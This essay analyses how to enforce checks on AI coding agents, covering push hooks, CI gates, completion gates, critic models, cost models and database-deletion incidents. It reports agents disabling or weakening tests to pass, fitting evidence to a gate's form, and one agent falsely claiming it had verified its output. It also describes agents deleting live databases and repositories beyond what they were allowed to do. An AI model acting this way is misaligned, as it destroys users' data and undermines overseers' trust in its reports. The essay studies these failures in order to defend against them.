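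| Agents kept pushing changes with missing permits after Meiklejohn wrote a push hook | Someone had to install the hook in each copy of the project | Yes |
| A permit passed on the agent's machine and failed in CI | The hook checked the files in the folder, not the version the agent was pushing | No |
| Outdated evidence reached CI | The hook updated the evidence file but didn't check that the update was part of the push | No |
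| Nobody could push anything | Each push updated the evidence file, and a new safeguard then refused the push because a file had changed | No |

The first two failures support Meiklejohn's conclusion that an optional guard works no better than an instruction. The CI check did fail pull requests that had no permit. He writes that all nine cases are now in the project's main branch, but doesn't say whether agents corrected the permits first or someone merged the changes anyway.

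The other three came from faults in the checks. Making those checks compulsory wouldn't have fixed them, and in the last case it made things worse, because the hook locked out everyone who used it, including the agent that had just installed it. The pseudocode gate avoids these faults by testing an exact version and keeping its log outside the files it tests.

In one case, the gate worked as designed but allowed a change that broke the app. An agent added an animation for favourite comments, with a valid permit and passing tests. The change crashed nearly every page once it had finished loading, but the test checked only for the expected spinner on the loading screen.

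During a live concert, Meiklejohn had to restore an earlier version directly through his hosting service, because a pull request would have taken about ten minutes to get through the permit gate and CI. A gate therefore needs an emergency route that only people can use. A team that keeps a log like the one in the pseudocode can let people roll back immediately to any version that has already passed. That version may still fail if something else, such as the database schema, has changed since.

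This is one practitioner's account of his own project. Claude wrote most of the fixes to the gate, and Meiklejohn approved them. He doesn't say how many changes followed the rules, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the count of nine. The case shows several ways a gate can fail, but not how often other teams would encounter them.

### Evidence that only satisfies the form

The animation's permits were valid, but they didn't show that the page worked. An agent can learn what a form requires from the gate's error messages and supply exactly that. Meiklejohn responded by making the gate check the app itself, changing the browser tests so that any uncaught error on a page fails CI.

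The gate should produce its own evidence wherever it can. If a CI server runs the importer's test, the agent doesn't have to submit a file stating that the test passed. Some of the permit's other fields, such as the risk level, may still help a reviewer, but the team should treat them as the agent's claims.

### Tests weakened to pass

Richardson saw Claude disable tests, remove the parts that failed and delete whole files. In one case, it proposed checking only that the program had saved its data, without checking that it had also sent the messages it was supposed to send.

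Rejecting disabled tests helps, but an agent can still delete a test or weaken what it checks. Running the tests from a protected copy is a stronger safeguard. But a complete ban on editing tests would go too far, because some changes make an old test wrong. For example, if an online shop's test expects British customers to see dates in the American order, the correct fix will fail that test. The team can let the agent propose a new version of the test and require a person to approve it separately from the code.

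### Flaky tests and false blocks

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) lists unpredictable builds and weak tests among the conditions that cause both agents and people to fail.

A small amount of flakiness can cause many false blocks. Suppose a suite has 200 tests, and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one test fails on correct code is

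1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Nearly one correct change in five would then fail the gate. The agent might go on to "repair" code that was already correct.

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and block the change only if the test fails again. In this example, that would reduce false blocks to about one in 5,000. But it also makes real intermittent faults easier to miss. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, requiring two failures lowers the chance of catching it from 50% to 25%.

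The team should record every failure, even if the rerun passes, and repair tests that often give different results on the same version of the code. Otherwise an agent can get past the gate by repeatedly trying to finish until the test happens to pass.

### Endless retries

Some conditions can't be met during a session. A test may need a password the agent doesn't have, or two tests may require opposite results. An agent blocked by a finish-time hook may then keep editing, which raises the cost and the risk of breaking something else.

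Anthropic tells developers to have the script check the marker for an earlier refusal and let the agent stop if it is set. This prevents a loop, but a script that does nothing else gives the agent only one chance to repair its work. Counting refusals, as in the pseudocode, allows several attempts. When a second model gives the verdict, the simpler version in Claude Code also lets that model mark the condition as impossible, which allows the session to end.

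Whichever method the team chooses, the agent should be able to report that it couldn't finish, so that it has less reason to weaken a test or misstate a result.

### Delay

A hook normally makes the agent wait until its script ends, and Claude Code allows most scripts ten minutes by default. A developer can run a slow test suite in the background instead, but the hook can then only provide feedback, not block the action.

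Delay becomes more serious when agents produce changes faster than the checks can process them. Suppose a CI server takes ten minutes per change and a team's agents produce ten changes an hour. The server can test only six, so the backlog grows by four an hour. After eight hours, 32 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait more than five hours. Osmani lists three responses: add capacity for checking, slow the agents down or lower the standard.

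A team can also reduce checking time by running just the linter and the most relevant tests during the session and saving the full suite for the merge. It can cancel the remaining jobs when an early one fails. Meiklejohn's CI originally kept running them on pull requests that already couldn't merge. GitHub's merge queue can test several changes as a group and require only the combined version to pass. This saves runs when most changes are correct, but when the group fails, someone has to find which change caused it.

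## Does stopping an agent at the finish improve its code?

Sending an agent back to work when it tries to finish can improve its code, but the gain is uncertain and can be expensive. In the broadest comparison available, eight such designs changed the share of tasks solved by between −0.5 and +6.2 percentage points on average. A separate model that looked for faults did at least as well, and cost less than the most effective of the eight.

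In all eight designs, the agent judged its own work again before it finished. The comparison therefore measures forced self-checking and can't show what happens when an agent has to pass an outside test.

### Four layers of verification

Zhang and colleagues divided their 17 designs into four layers, according to when the harness intervenes and who checks the work.

- **Initial instructions** tell the agent at the outset to run what it changed as a user would, read the output and fix any faults. The two designs differ in where this text goes: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or the user's request.
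- **Reminders** arrive during the work. In three designs, the harness tells the agent up to four times per run that it should run the code it has edited.
- **Completion gates** act when the agent tries to finish. The eight designs each send one message. Five ask the agent to inspect or run its work, and three say that an automated check has found the task incomplete.
- **Independent review** brings in a second model, the critic. In four designs, the critic runs its own tests in the agent's working environment and reports faults for the agent to repair.

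The researchers tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, running each model three times on every task. Without any of these layers, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how much each layer changed those averages.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench, change in points | SWE-bench, change in points | Terminal-Bench cost (baseline = 1) | SWE-bench cost (baseline = 1) |
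|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gates that ask for a recheck | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 (early version) | 1.20 (early version) |
| Gates that reject completion | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

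Reminders cost little because agents' output fell by 14% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by 7% to 10% on SWE-bench. Agents also checked their work more often with reminders. Without them, only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns on Terminal-Bench led to a recognisable check, or 7.3% to 16.5% when checks in the same turn are included. When the harness sent a reminder after each edit, worded as a user's message, agents ran a recognisable check within two turns of 58% to 72% of the reminders. The two measures use different time windows, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap.

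Accuracy rose much less than checking did. That reminder raised accuracy by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 0.3 on SWE-bench. One reason is that an agent can run the wrong check after a reminder. In one task, the agent had to stop lines of a document from overflowing by replacing words with approved synonyms. After a reminder, Kimi-K2.7-Code compiled the document, saw no overflow warnings and finished, but some of its replacements weren't on the approved list. In the baseline run, the same model checked every replacement against the list and passed.

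### Asking for a recheck or rejecting the work

Three of the completion gates sent the agent a message that "an automated verification pass" had found the task incomplete and that the agent must keep working. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any check that produced this message. The harness sent it when the agent first stopped, whether or not the work was correct.

Agents did far more work after a rejection worded as a user's message than after a request to inspect their changes. On Terminal-Bench, the median run continued for 12 to 19 more steps after the rejection, and agents changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs that received it, depending on the model. After the request to inspect their changes, they took four to six more steps and changed files in 38% to 66% of runs.

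On SWE-bench, the three rejecting gates raised scores by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 1.1 for the five that prompted a recheck. An agent may be inclined to confirm work it has just declared finished unless it is told that the work is wrong, which gives it a reason to look for a fault. But the difference was much smaller on Terminal-Bench, where the averages were 4.0 and 3.3 points.

Some agents never stopped before the end of the run, presumably because they ran out of time. The share of runs that the ordinary user-worded rejection missed ranged from 10% for Qwen3.7-Max to 48% for Kimi. In the early version, the harness also sent the message once 80% of the time limit had passed, which raised the average gain from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. The early request for a recheck gained 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 on SWE-bench at a much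 lower cost, which makes it the best value among the completion gates.

### One repair and one harm

In the task that shows a gate working, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression to extract dates from log lines containing an IP address. The agent wrote one that matched a date only if it came after the address, tested it and declared the task done, but the harness rejected the work.

The agent ran 26 more cases, and all of them passed. It then tried a line with the date first, "2023-05-15 192.168.1.1", and the pattern matched nothing. The agent reread the requirement, saw that the order didn't matter, and removed its assumption about order. The new pattern passed the hidden test. In the baseline run, the same model finished after 39 of its own tests had passed, but its pattern failed the hidden test.

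The rejection contained no information about the fault. It gave the agent another attempt, and the agent happened to use part of that attempt on the right case. A failing test, like the web shop's importer test, would have shown the agent where to look.

In the harmful case, Kimi had to set up a Git server that publishes two branches of a project as two web pages. Each page had to show an exact line of text, such as "main branch content". After Kimi finished the set-up, the harness prompted it to run its work the way a user would.

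Kimi acted on the request. It cloned the project, added extra words to the pages, committed the changes and pushed them to the server to see whether the pages updated. They did, but Kimi left its test text on the live pages and failed the hidden test. Kimi wrote in its closing message that it had rerun the full workflow and verified the real output. In the baseline run, it had also tried out the server, but then restored the required text and passed.

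The same task also went wrong under initial instructions, when Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages. In both runs, the agent ran its tests directly on the work it was about to deliver. Running the checks on a clean copy, as the pseudocode gate does, prevents this problem.

Zhang and colleagues chose these runs to illustrate what can happen, and each comparison involves only two runs. Kimi might have left its test text behind in another run without a gate.

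### Results by model

The results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table compares a request to run and check the work, the early rejection, and one form of independent review. Each cell gives the change in points on Terminal-Bench, then on SWE-bench.

| Model | Request to run and check | Early rejection | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +10.7 / −5.7 | +8.3 / +2.3 | +19.0 / 0.0 |
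| Qwen3.8-Max | +12.0 / +4.6 | +8.0 / +1.1 | +10.7 / +4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | +1.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / +11.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +8.3 / −1.1 | +17.9 / +4.6 | +9.5 / +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −10.7 / 0.0 | +1.2 / +9.2 | +3.6 / +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −3.6 / −3.4 | 0.0 / +3.4 | −1.2 / +17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +1.2 / +2.3 | +7.1 / +11.5 | +7.1 / +13.8 |
| Average | +2.6 / −0.5 | +6.0 / +6.2 | +6.9 / +6.6 |

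It would be tempting to read this table as advice on which design suits which model, but the samples are too small. Most of the Terminal-Bench results move in steps of about 1.2 points, which implies about 84 runs per model and design, so a gain of 1.2 points is a single extra success. If each run were an independent trial with a 55% chance of success, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two sets of 84 runs would be

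1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 84) ≈ 15 points

Because both sets use the same tasks, the true margin for those tasks is probably narrower, but most of the single-model figures could still be due to chance. For the average of all seven models, the same calculation gives a margin of about six points on Terminal-Bench and five on SWE-bench. An average gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of any effect, and the best gate and the best form of review can't be ranked with confidence. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

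These margins cover only the random variation between reruns of the same tasks. About 30 tasks can't represent all programming work, so the uncertainty about a new project is greater.

Most comparisons also use the same baseline runs for every design, so an unlucky baseline would make every design look better than it is. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, improved on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, by 3.6 to 19.0 points. It may respond well to any prompt to verify its work, or its baseline may have been low by chance. The choice of tasks could also inflate the gains. The researchers adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing baseline results, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. If the same runs then served as the comparison, tasks the model had failed through bad luck would tend to improve under any design.

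Comparisons between groups of designs are more reliable, because they pool more runs and any error in the baseline cancels out. In one such comparison, rejecting did better than asking on SWE-bench. In another, the four review designs gained an average of 7.7 points on Terminal-Bench, while the eight completion gates gained an average of 3.6.

### The agent still gives the verdict

According to the rules in Zhang and colleagues' appendix, each completion gate sends its message once and accepts the agent's next attempt to finish. None of the gates requires an outside test to pass. An agent could reply "I have checked, and everything works" without running anything, and the harness would let it finish. It could also run the tests, see a failure and finish anyway.

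Zhang and colleagues recommend against self-checking at the finish because of its overhead. Their advice applies to a gate that reopens the work and relies on the agent to reassess it, but not to a hook that runs the project's test suite and blocks the session from ending while a test fails. Such a hook adds little overhead when the work is correct.

A gate that relies on the agent's verdict can also make work worse over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes 54 cycles in which an agent tried to improve its work and claimed success every time. The gate accepted every claim, but the measured change was zero or negative in 56% of the cycles, and the work ended 19% below the best state it had reached. A gate that compared the measurements could have kept that best version.

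### Why a separate reviewer does better

In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues always used Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic, which cost less per token than most of the coding models. They gave it the task and either the agent's changes alone or the changes with a full record of the session. They instructed it to list the task's requirements, test each one by running the finished work, and calculate the expected answers independently of the agent's method. The critic could write temporary test files but not alter the work.

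In one task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a payment-processing program from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. The Python version matched the original on every transaction the agent tried. The critic tried a payment that took an account below zero. The original program stored the balance without a minus sign, but the Python version added one, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it, and its work passed the hidden test, which the baseline run failed.

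A critic may find such faults because it hasn't spent the session building the program and has no earlier conclusion to defend. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this independence, because the critic also differed from the working agent in its model, context and much longer instructions, and it returned a specific failure rather than a general request to check. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the working agent with the critic's full instructions, which would help to separate these causes.

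The review results also depend on a few models. On SWE-bench, Kimi gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from review. Without Kimi, the average gains for the four review designs fall from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8, while the average gain for early rejection rises to 6.7. Review still cost much less, but for the other six models it was no more accurate than the strongest gate.

People also compared games, charts and other visual work from 18 tasks without knowing which design had produced it. Net preference is the percentage of comparisons a design won against the baseline minus the percentage it lost. Initial instructions and reminders each scored −3.2 points, an early recheck +2.7 and the four review designs +13.2 to +23.8. The review designs scored much higher with one model, Qwen3.8-Max, at +71 to +92 points, than with the other six, which averaged about +4 to +13. All four review designs were still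 ahead for those six models, though the weakest led the early recheck only slightly.

More review brought diminishing returns on Terminal-Bench:

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent received all their findings together and revised the work once. The differences between the larger settings are too small to rank them. A second round lowered Kimi's score from 60.7% to 58.3%, so another review doesn't always help.

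Independent review wasn't a blocking gate in this experiment either. If the critic objected, the agent had one chance to respond, and in the standard version the harness accepted whatever it delivered next. In a run with GLM-5.2, the critic correctly found that the program didn't clean up after a cancelled task, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could fix the fault. In Hamdi and colleagues' two-model arrangement, by contrast, the tester decided whether to submit the program.

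### An audit that rarely changed the code

A larger experiment suggests that long and demanding instructions aren't enough when an agent checks its own work. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested a self-verification hook on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B. After the agent submitted a patch, the harness prompted it to assume the patch was wrong. The agent had to work out the correct result from the bug report alone, try to break its patch with unusual inputs, and run the existing tests for every file it had changed. The harness repeated this audit up to three times.

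| | One attempt | Attempt with self-verification hook |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 189 (37.8%) | 184 (36.8%) |
| Agent steps | 41,332 | 189,371 |
| Steps per solved task | 219 | 1,029 |

With the hook, the agent took about 4.6 times as many steps and solved five fewer of the 500 tasks. That difference could easily be chance, so it suggests no measurable benefit rather than harm. In 78% to 85% of the audits, the agent changed no code. It usually returned to the same place in the program and accepted its first answer again.

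This fits Zhang and colleagues' results on SWE-bench, where four of the five gates that prompted a recheck changed the average by no more than 1.5 points. The model here was small, though, and a stronger one might find more of its own mistakes.

Mohsin and colleagues got much better results with differential verification, a procedure in which the harness, rather than the agent, decides whether a patch works. The agent writes a test meant to reproduce the bug, and the harness runs it with and without the patch. If the test passes both times, it didn't detect the bug, so the harness gives the patch no credit and looks elsewhere. If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the harness can stop the search. Otherwise it tries again, with up to eight combinations of location and approach.

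This procedure solved 264 tasks (52.8%) in 132,697 steps. Simply making eight attempts solved 234 (46.8%) in 275,943 steps. The researchers then removed parts of the procedure one at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 52.8% | 503 |
| No early stopping | 52.8% | 728 |
| No check of existing tests or changed lines | 52.2% | 511 |
| No rejection of unpromising locations | 51.2% | 598 |
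| Four combinations instead of eight | 49.2% | 452 |
| No run with the patch removed | 47.4% | 665 |

Removing the second run of the test caused the largest loss. The table reports results for the parts of differential verification, not the self-verification hook, and the full procedure also tries several patches. The results therefore support using a better source for the verdict, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from making the verdict binding.

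Differential verification would still miss the web shop's fault. A test with "03/04/2026" gives 4 March without the patch and 3 April with it, which is the change the harness looks for. The importer's existing test would fail, but this only lowers the patch's score from 1.2 to 1.0, at which the search can still stop. The scoring rule treats such a failure as older than the patch. Agents in Wang and colleagues' benchmark often explained failing tests the same way.

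### No direct trial of an optional and a compulsory check

The cleanest way to measure the effect of enforcement would be a trial that gives the same agent the same check, optional in one arm and compulsory in the other. Four searches of the preprint server that carries much of this research found no such trial, though a company may have run one privately or published it elsewhere.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using test results, rather than the agent's judgment, to decide whether work moves forward, but acknowledges that its two main sources give no controlled estimate of the benefit. Rombaut also leaves controlled comparisons of agent loops to future work. He suggests that how a harness runs tests may matter more than whether the model chooses to write them.

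Several experiments come close:

- *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a hook that nudged the agent to run the failing test when it seemed about to submit. The prompt already contained the same rule. Adding the hook raised the score from 62.5 to 72.5 on the tasks used to develop the harness, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. The agent could also ignore the nudge.
- *Beneath the Surface* (2026) separates written instructions from a guard that can replace the agent's completion signal with a warning, for example about an unresolved failure. The instructions and the guard cover partly different things, so a comparison between them would vary more than compulsion.
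- *Mingbird* (2026) describes a finish gate that runs the task's own tests if the working folder contains a test file. All three arms of its experiment make the agent reread the task, which keeps the effect of rereading separate from that of the guards. They don't compare an optional test with a compulsory version of it.
- Tao and colleagues' harness ran every test automatically, but the agent could submit a patch that still failed.

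*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study outside programming, offers a useful model for the missing trial. It tested airline customer-service agents with and without gates that could refuse an action. Both versions ran through the same code, and the gates were the only difference between them.

An experiment on coding agents would be more informative with three arms than with two. In the optional arm, the agent could run the test suite at any time. In the automatic arm, the harness would run the suite at the finish and show the agent the result, but let it stop even if tests failed. In the binding arm, a failure would keep the session open up to a fixed limit, after which the harness would reject the work. Comparing the optional and automatic arms would show how much skipped checks hurt the code, and comparing the automatic and binding arms would show how much ignored failures hurt it.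 The researchers would grade all the code with hidden tests and count how often the binding gate rejected correct work.

### What CI stops in real projects

CI provides observational evidence about checks outside the agent's control. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, 2026) examined about 33,000 GitHub pull requests from five coding agents. The unmerged ones tended to be larger and touch more files, and they often failed the project's CI checks. Ehsani also analysed 600 pull requests by hand to find out why they weren't merged. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most of the rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

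Other studies disagree about how large a part CI plays in whether pull requests are merged. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 8,106 fix-related pull requests involving agents. The two most common reasons that fixes went unmerged were failing tests and another pull request having already solved the problem. Build and deployment failures were comparatively rare.

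*VeeReview* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Abujadallah and colleagues, who used the same collection of agent pull requests. They found that projects rejected 46.41% of the agents' proposed fixes, and they classified a random sample of 306 unmerged fixes by reason, using 14 categories. Inactivity was the most common reason, at 17.3%, and CI failure accounted for 6.9%. These figures imply that CI failure was the recorded reason for rejecting about 3% of all the proposed fixes.

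The studies may have classified the same kind of event differently. If a maintainer sees a failed check and never returns, one researcher could record a test failure and another could record inactivity. Both labels could be right, since the failed check may be why the maintainer lost interest.

Even a precise count of rejections wouldn't measure CI's benefit. It would omit CI's most useful work, which is when a check fails, the agent repairs its code, and the project merges the pull request. The count can also include false blocks from flaky tests. A failed check doesn't prove that CI stopped the change, because some projects let maintainers merge despite a failure. To estimate the benefit, a researcher would need the full history of each pull request: which checks the project required, what failed first, whether the failure reflected a real fault, and what changed before the merge.

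## When does self-checking suffice, and when is enforcement needed?

Self-checking is enough when faults are easy to fix later, or when the agent almost always runs a good check and acts on the result. A gate is worth adding when a missed fault would cause serious problems, when nobody is watching the agent, or when other people need proof that the check ran. If an action can't be undone, the check must run first, and a person should approve the plan.

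A simple model shows how these conditions trade off against one another. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

### A model of escaped faults

The model uses four probabilities:

- *e* is the chance that the agent's first version of a change is faulty.
- *q* is the chance that the agent runs the check and heeds the result.
- *d* is the chance that the check detects the fault.
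- *r* is the chance that the agent repairs a fault once the check has detected it.

Feedback removes a fault only if the agent runs the check, the check detects the fault and the agent repairs it. The share of changes that still contain a fault is therefore

escaped faults with feedback = e(1 − qdr)

A binding gate always runs the check, and a fault that the check detects can't get through, whether or not the agent manages to repair it:

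escaped faults with a gate = e(1 − d)

The gate removes the difference between the two, which is ed(1 − qr).

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, with e = 0.30, q = 0.80, d = 0.60 and r = 0.90. Thirty of the changes are faulty at first, and the check can't detect 12 of those faults. With feedback alone, the agent skips or ignores the check for another 3.6 faults and fails to repair 1.4 more, so 17.0 escape. A gate stops those 3.6 and 1.4, so only the 12.0 undetectable faults escape.

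| Situation | Escapes with feedback | Escapes with a gate | Gate's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 17.0% | 12.0% | 5.0 |
| Agent checks more reliably (q = 0.98) | 14.1% | 12.0% | 2.1 |
| Better check (d = 0.90) | 10.6% | 3.0% | 7.6 |
| Agent fits its work to the gate (d falls to 0.45 with the gate only) | 17.0% | 16.5% | 0.5 |

A better check with feedback alone lets fewer faults through than a weaker check with a gate (10.6% against 12.0%). A team with weak tests should therefore improve them before it spends much effort on enforcement. But the gate's advantage over feedback alone grows from 5.0 to 7.6 percentage points as the check improves, because skipping a better check misses more faults that it would have caught.

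In the last row, the gate gives the agent a reason to weaken a test or tailor code to it, and almost all the benefit disappears. If d fell below about 0.43 (the value of qdr), the gate would do worse than feedback.

If the harness ran the check automatically and the agent heeded every result, 13.8% of changes would contain an escaped fault. This would achieve about two-thirds of the gate's improvement without blocking any work. The rest comes from the gate's ability to reject work.

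The most important unknown is q, which varies greatly between models. At the checking rates given earlier, a gate would reduce escaped faults by a further 17.4 points for GPT-5.3-Codex (4%) and 3.1 points for GPT-5.5 (92%), if both models acted on every result.

The model also assumes that the four probabilities are independent. If an agent skips checks mostly on hard changes, where faults are more likely, the formula underestimates the value of a gate. If repairs often introduce new faults that the check can't detect, both arrangements perform worse than the model predicts.

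### When a gate pays for itself

A gate also has costs. Let L be the loss from an escaped fault, beyond what it would have cost to fix before acceptance. Let f be the chance that the gate refuses a correct change, B the cost of sorting out such a false block, and C the cost of the extra running time for each change. The gate pays when

ed(1 − qr)L > (1 − e)fB + C

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents on an average change, and the right side is what the gate costs. Suppose that 1% of correct changes meet a false block, that each one takes $30 of someone's time, and that the extra running time costs 50 cents. The gate then costs 71 cents per change. Dividing by ed(1 − qr) gives the smallest loss at which it pays:

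| Situation | The gate pays if an escaped fault costs more than |
|---|---|
| Starting values | $14 |
| Agent checks more reliably (q = 0.98) | $33 |
| Flaky tests block 18% of correct changes | $85 |
| Agent fits its work to the gate (d falls to 0.45) | $131 |

The third row uses the suite of 200 slightly flaky tests described earlier. Repairing those tests would strengthen the case for a gate more than making the agent less reliable would, which is a good reason to repair them first. The running cost also depends on the kind of gate. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, rejecting finished work added 48% to 76% to the cost of a run.

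Factories faced the same choice long before coding agents existed. The statistician W. Edwards Deming asked when a manufacturer should inspect the parts it receives. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, gives his rule: inspect every part if the share of defective parts is greater than

cost of inspecting one part / cost of accepting a defective part

Otherwise, inspect none. The condition for a gate reduces to this rule if nobody would otherwise run the check, the check detects every fault and it never refuses a correct change. (Set q = 0, d = 1 and f = 0, and what remains is e > C/L.)

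Baudin considers the logic sound but says the cost of accepting a defect is hard to estimate because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. L is also hard to estimate. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, Deming's rule also assumes that the manufacturer tests the final product and that a defective part will make the product fail. Software often doesn't meet these conditions. In the web shop, a broken importer could misfile payments for months without failing any later test, so L has to include the cost of faults that stay hidden.

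A team that starts using a new agent doesn't know e or q. Baudin's advice about suppliers carries over well: inspect everything from a new or untrusted one until the situation improves. For the amount of trust a clean record deserves, he uses Laplace's rule of succession. If something has gone right in c of n past cases, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it goes right next time is

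(c + 1) / (n + 2)

If the shop's agent ran the full suite in all of its last 50 sessions, the estimated probability that it will do so in the next session is 51/52, or 98%. The shop can measure this while a gate is in place by counting the logged sessions in which the agent ran the suite before the gate did. The estimate assumes that the next session resembles the earlier ones, so the count should restart when the model changes.

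### Four cases

The model gives different answers for different kinds of work.

| Case | Feedback | Blocking gate | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototype | A quick check the agent may run | Only on access to real data and systems | None |
| Routine change with fast, reliable tests | Tests during the session | The full suite before merging | The project's usual review |
| Unattended run of many changes | Tests throughout | Every change, with some tests the agent can't see | The plan, refused changes and a sample of accepted ones |
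| Irreversible action | A rehearsal on a copy | Before the action | The plan and the exact command |

Feedback is enough for a throwaway prototype if an escaped fault costs $5 of someone's time, because the gate then costs 71 cents per change and prevents only 25 cents of loss. Osmani reproduces a list by the software executive Guillermo Rauch of situations in which a developer may not need to read the code, such as a prototype, throwaway code or a program with no users, and observes that the stakes are low in every case. But the stakes also depend on what the agent can access. If it has the password to the shop's live database, a mistake can cost far more than $5, even when the agent is only building a prototype.

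For a routine change where an escaped fault costs $200, the gate prevents about $10 of loss per change at the starting values, or about $4 if q is 0.98. Fast, reliable tests keep the costs low, so the shop should let the agent run tests as it works and also require the full suite before merging.

*Deterministic guarantees*, a practitioner's guide, recommends running a code formatter after each edit during a session but waiting until the end of the turn to run linters, type checkers and tests. Halfway through a change, an agent may have renamed a function but not yet updated its callers. A check at that point reports errors that the agent was about to remove, and the agent may try to "fix" unfinished code in response.

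The guide also recommends blocking leaked passwords, dangerous commands and broken syntax, but only warning about lesser problems such as minor style faults. Blocking too much teaches agents and people to look for ways around the gate. In the model, this raises f and eventually lowers d.

In an unattended run, faults accumulate because nobody looks at the work between changes. If ten changes build on one another and their faults are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 15% with feedback, 28% with the gate, and 74% with the gate and the better check (d = 0.90). An overnight run therefore needs both enforcement and a stronger check, especially since agents rarely notice errors they made in earlier stages.

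The gate also helps people decide which changes to review. In a run of 200 changes with the better check, about seven would be waiting for a person in the morning. The agent would have failed to repair about five of them, and the other one or two would be false blocks. About six faults would have got through, so someone should also review a sample of the accepted changes. Osmani similarly suggests basing an agent's freedom on a change's risk, the evidence for the change and the agent's track record.

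Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable if its output is the final action.

**An irreversible action.** Feedback after an irreversible action comes too late to repair the damage. In the model, r is zero, so the share of escaped faults with feedback is e, however good the check is. Suppose the shop's agent converts stored payment dates to a new format, reads them with the day first, and deletes the original text. Every payment dated "03/25/2026" ends up with no date, and a test that fails afterwards can't restore it.

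A gate can be justified even when mistakes are rare, if each one is expensive enough. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of actions (e = 0.01), the check catches 60% of mistakes (d = 0.60), and each uncaught mistake loses $50,000. Checking before the action then prevents an average loss of $300 per action but leaves an average loss of $200. Other protections are therefore still needed, such as backups to reduce the size of the loss and narrow permissions to reduce the chance that the agent can cause it.

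### What went wrong in three deletions

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I'm to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports a developer's account of one such loss. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare versions of the database's structure. For this, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables.

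The agent noticed the damage a few minutes later and told the developer at once, which helped with the recovery but couldn't prevent the loss. Backups and other sources preserved much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill the site.

Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and confirmation before commands such as `prisma migrate`, `drop` and `truncate`. A filter that looked only for `drop` and `truncate` would have let this command through, because Prisma did the deleting. *Deterministic guarantees* suggests rehearsing each migration on a throwaway database, but this agent mistook the live database for a throwaway one. The harness should therefore create the copy and supply its address, and the agent shouldn't have the live database's password during the rehearsal.

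*AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. It assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. The company's newest remaining backup was three months old.

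After deleting the production environment, the agent wrote that it had broken its own rules by guessing instead of verifying. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that safety rules in prompts don't work as enforceable controls. The access token was meant for a limited purpose but allowed much more, and Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation. A narrower token or a required confirmation, neither of which depends on the project's test suite, would have put a barrier outside the agent's control.

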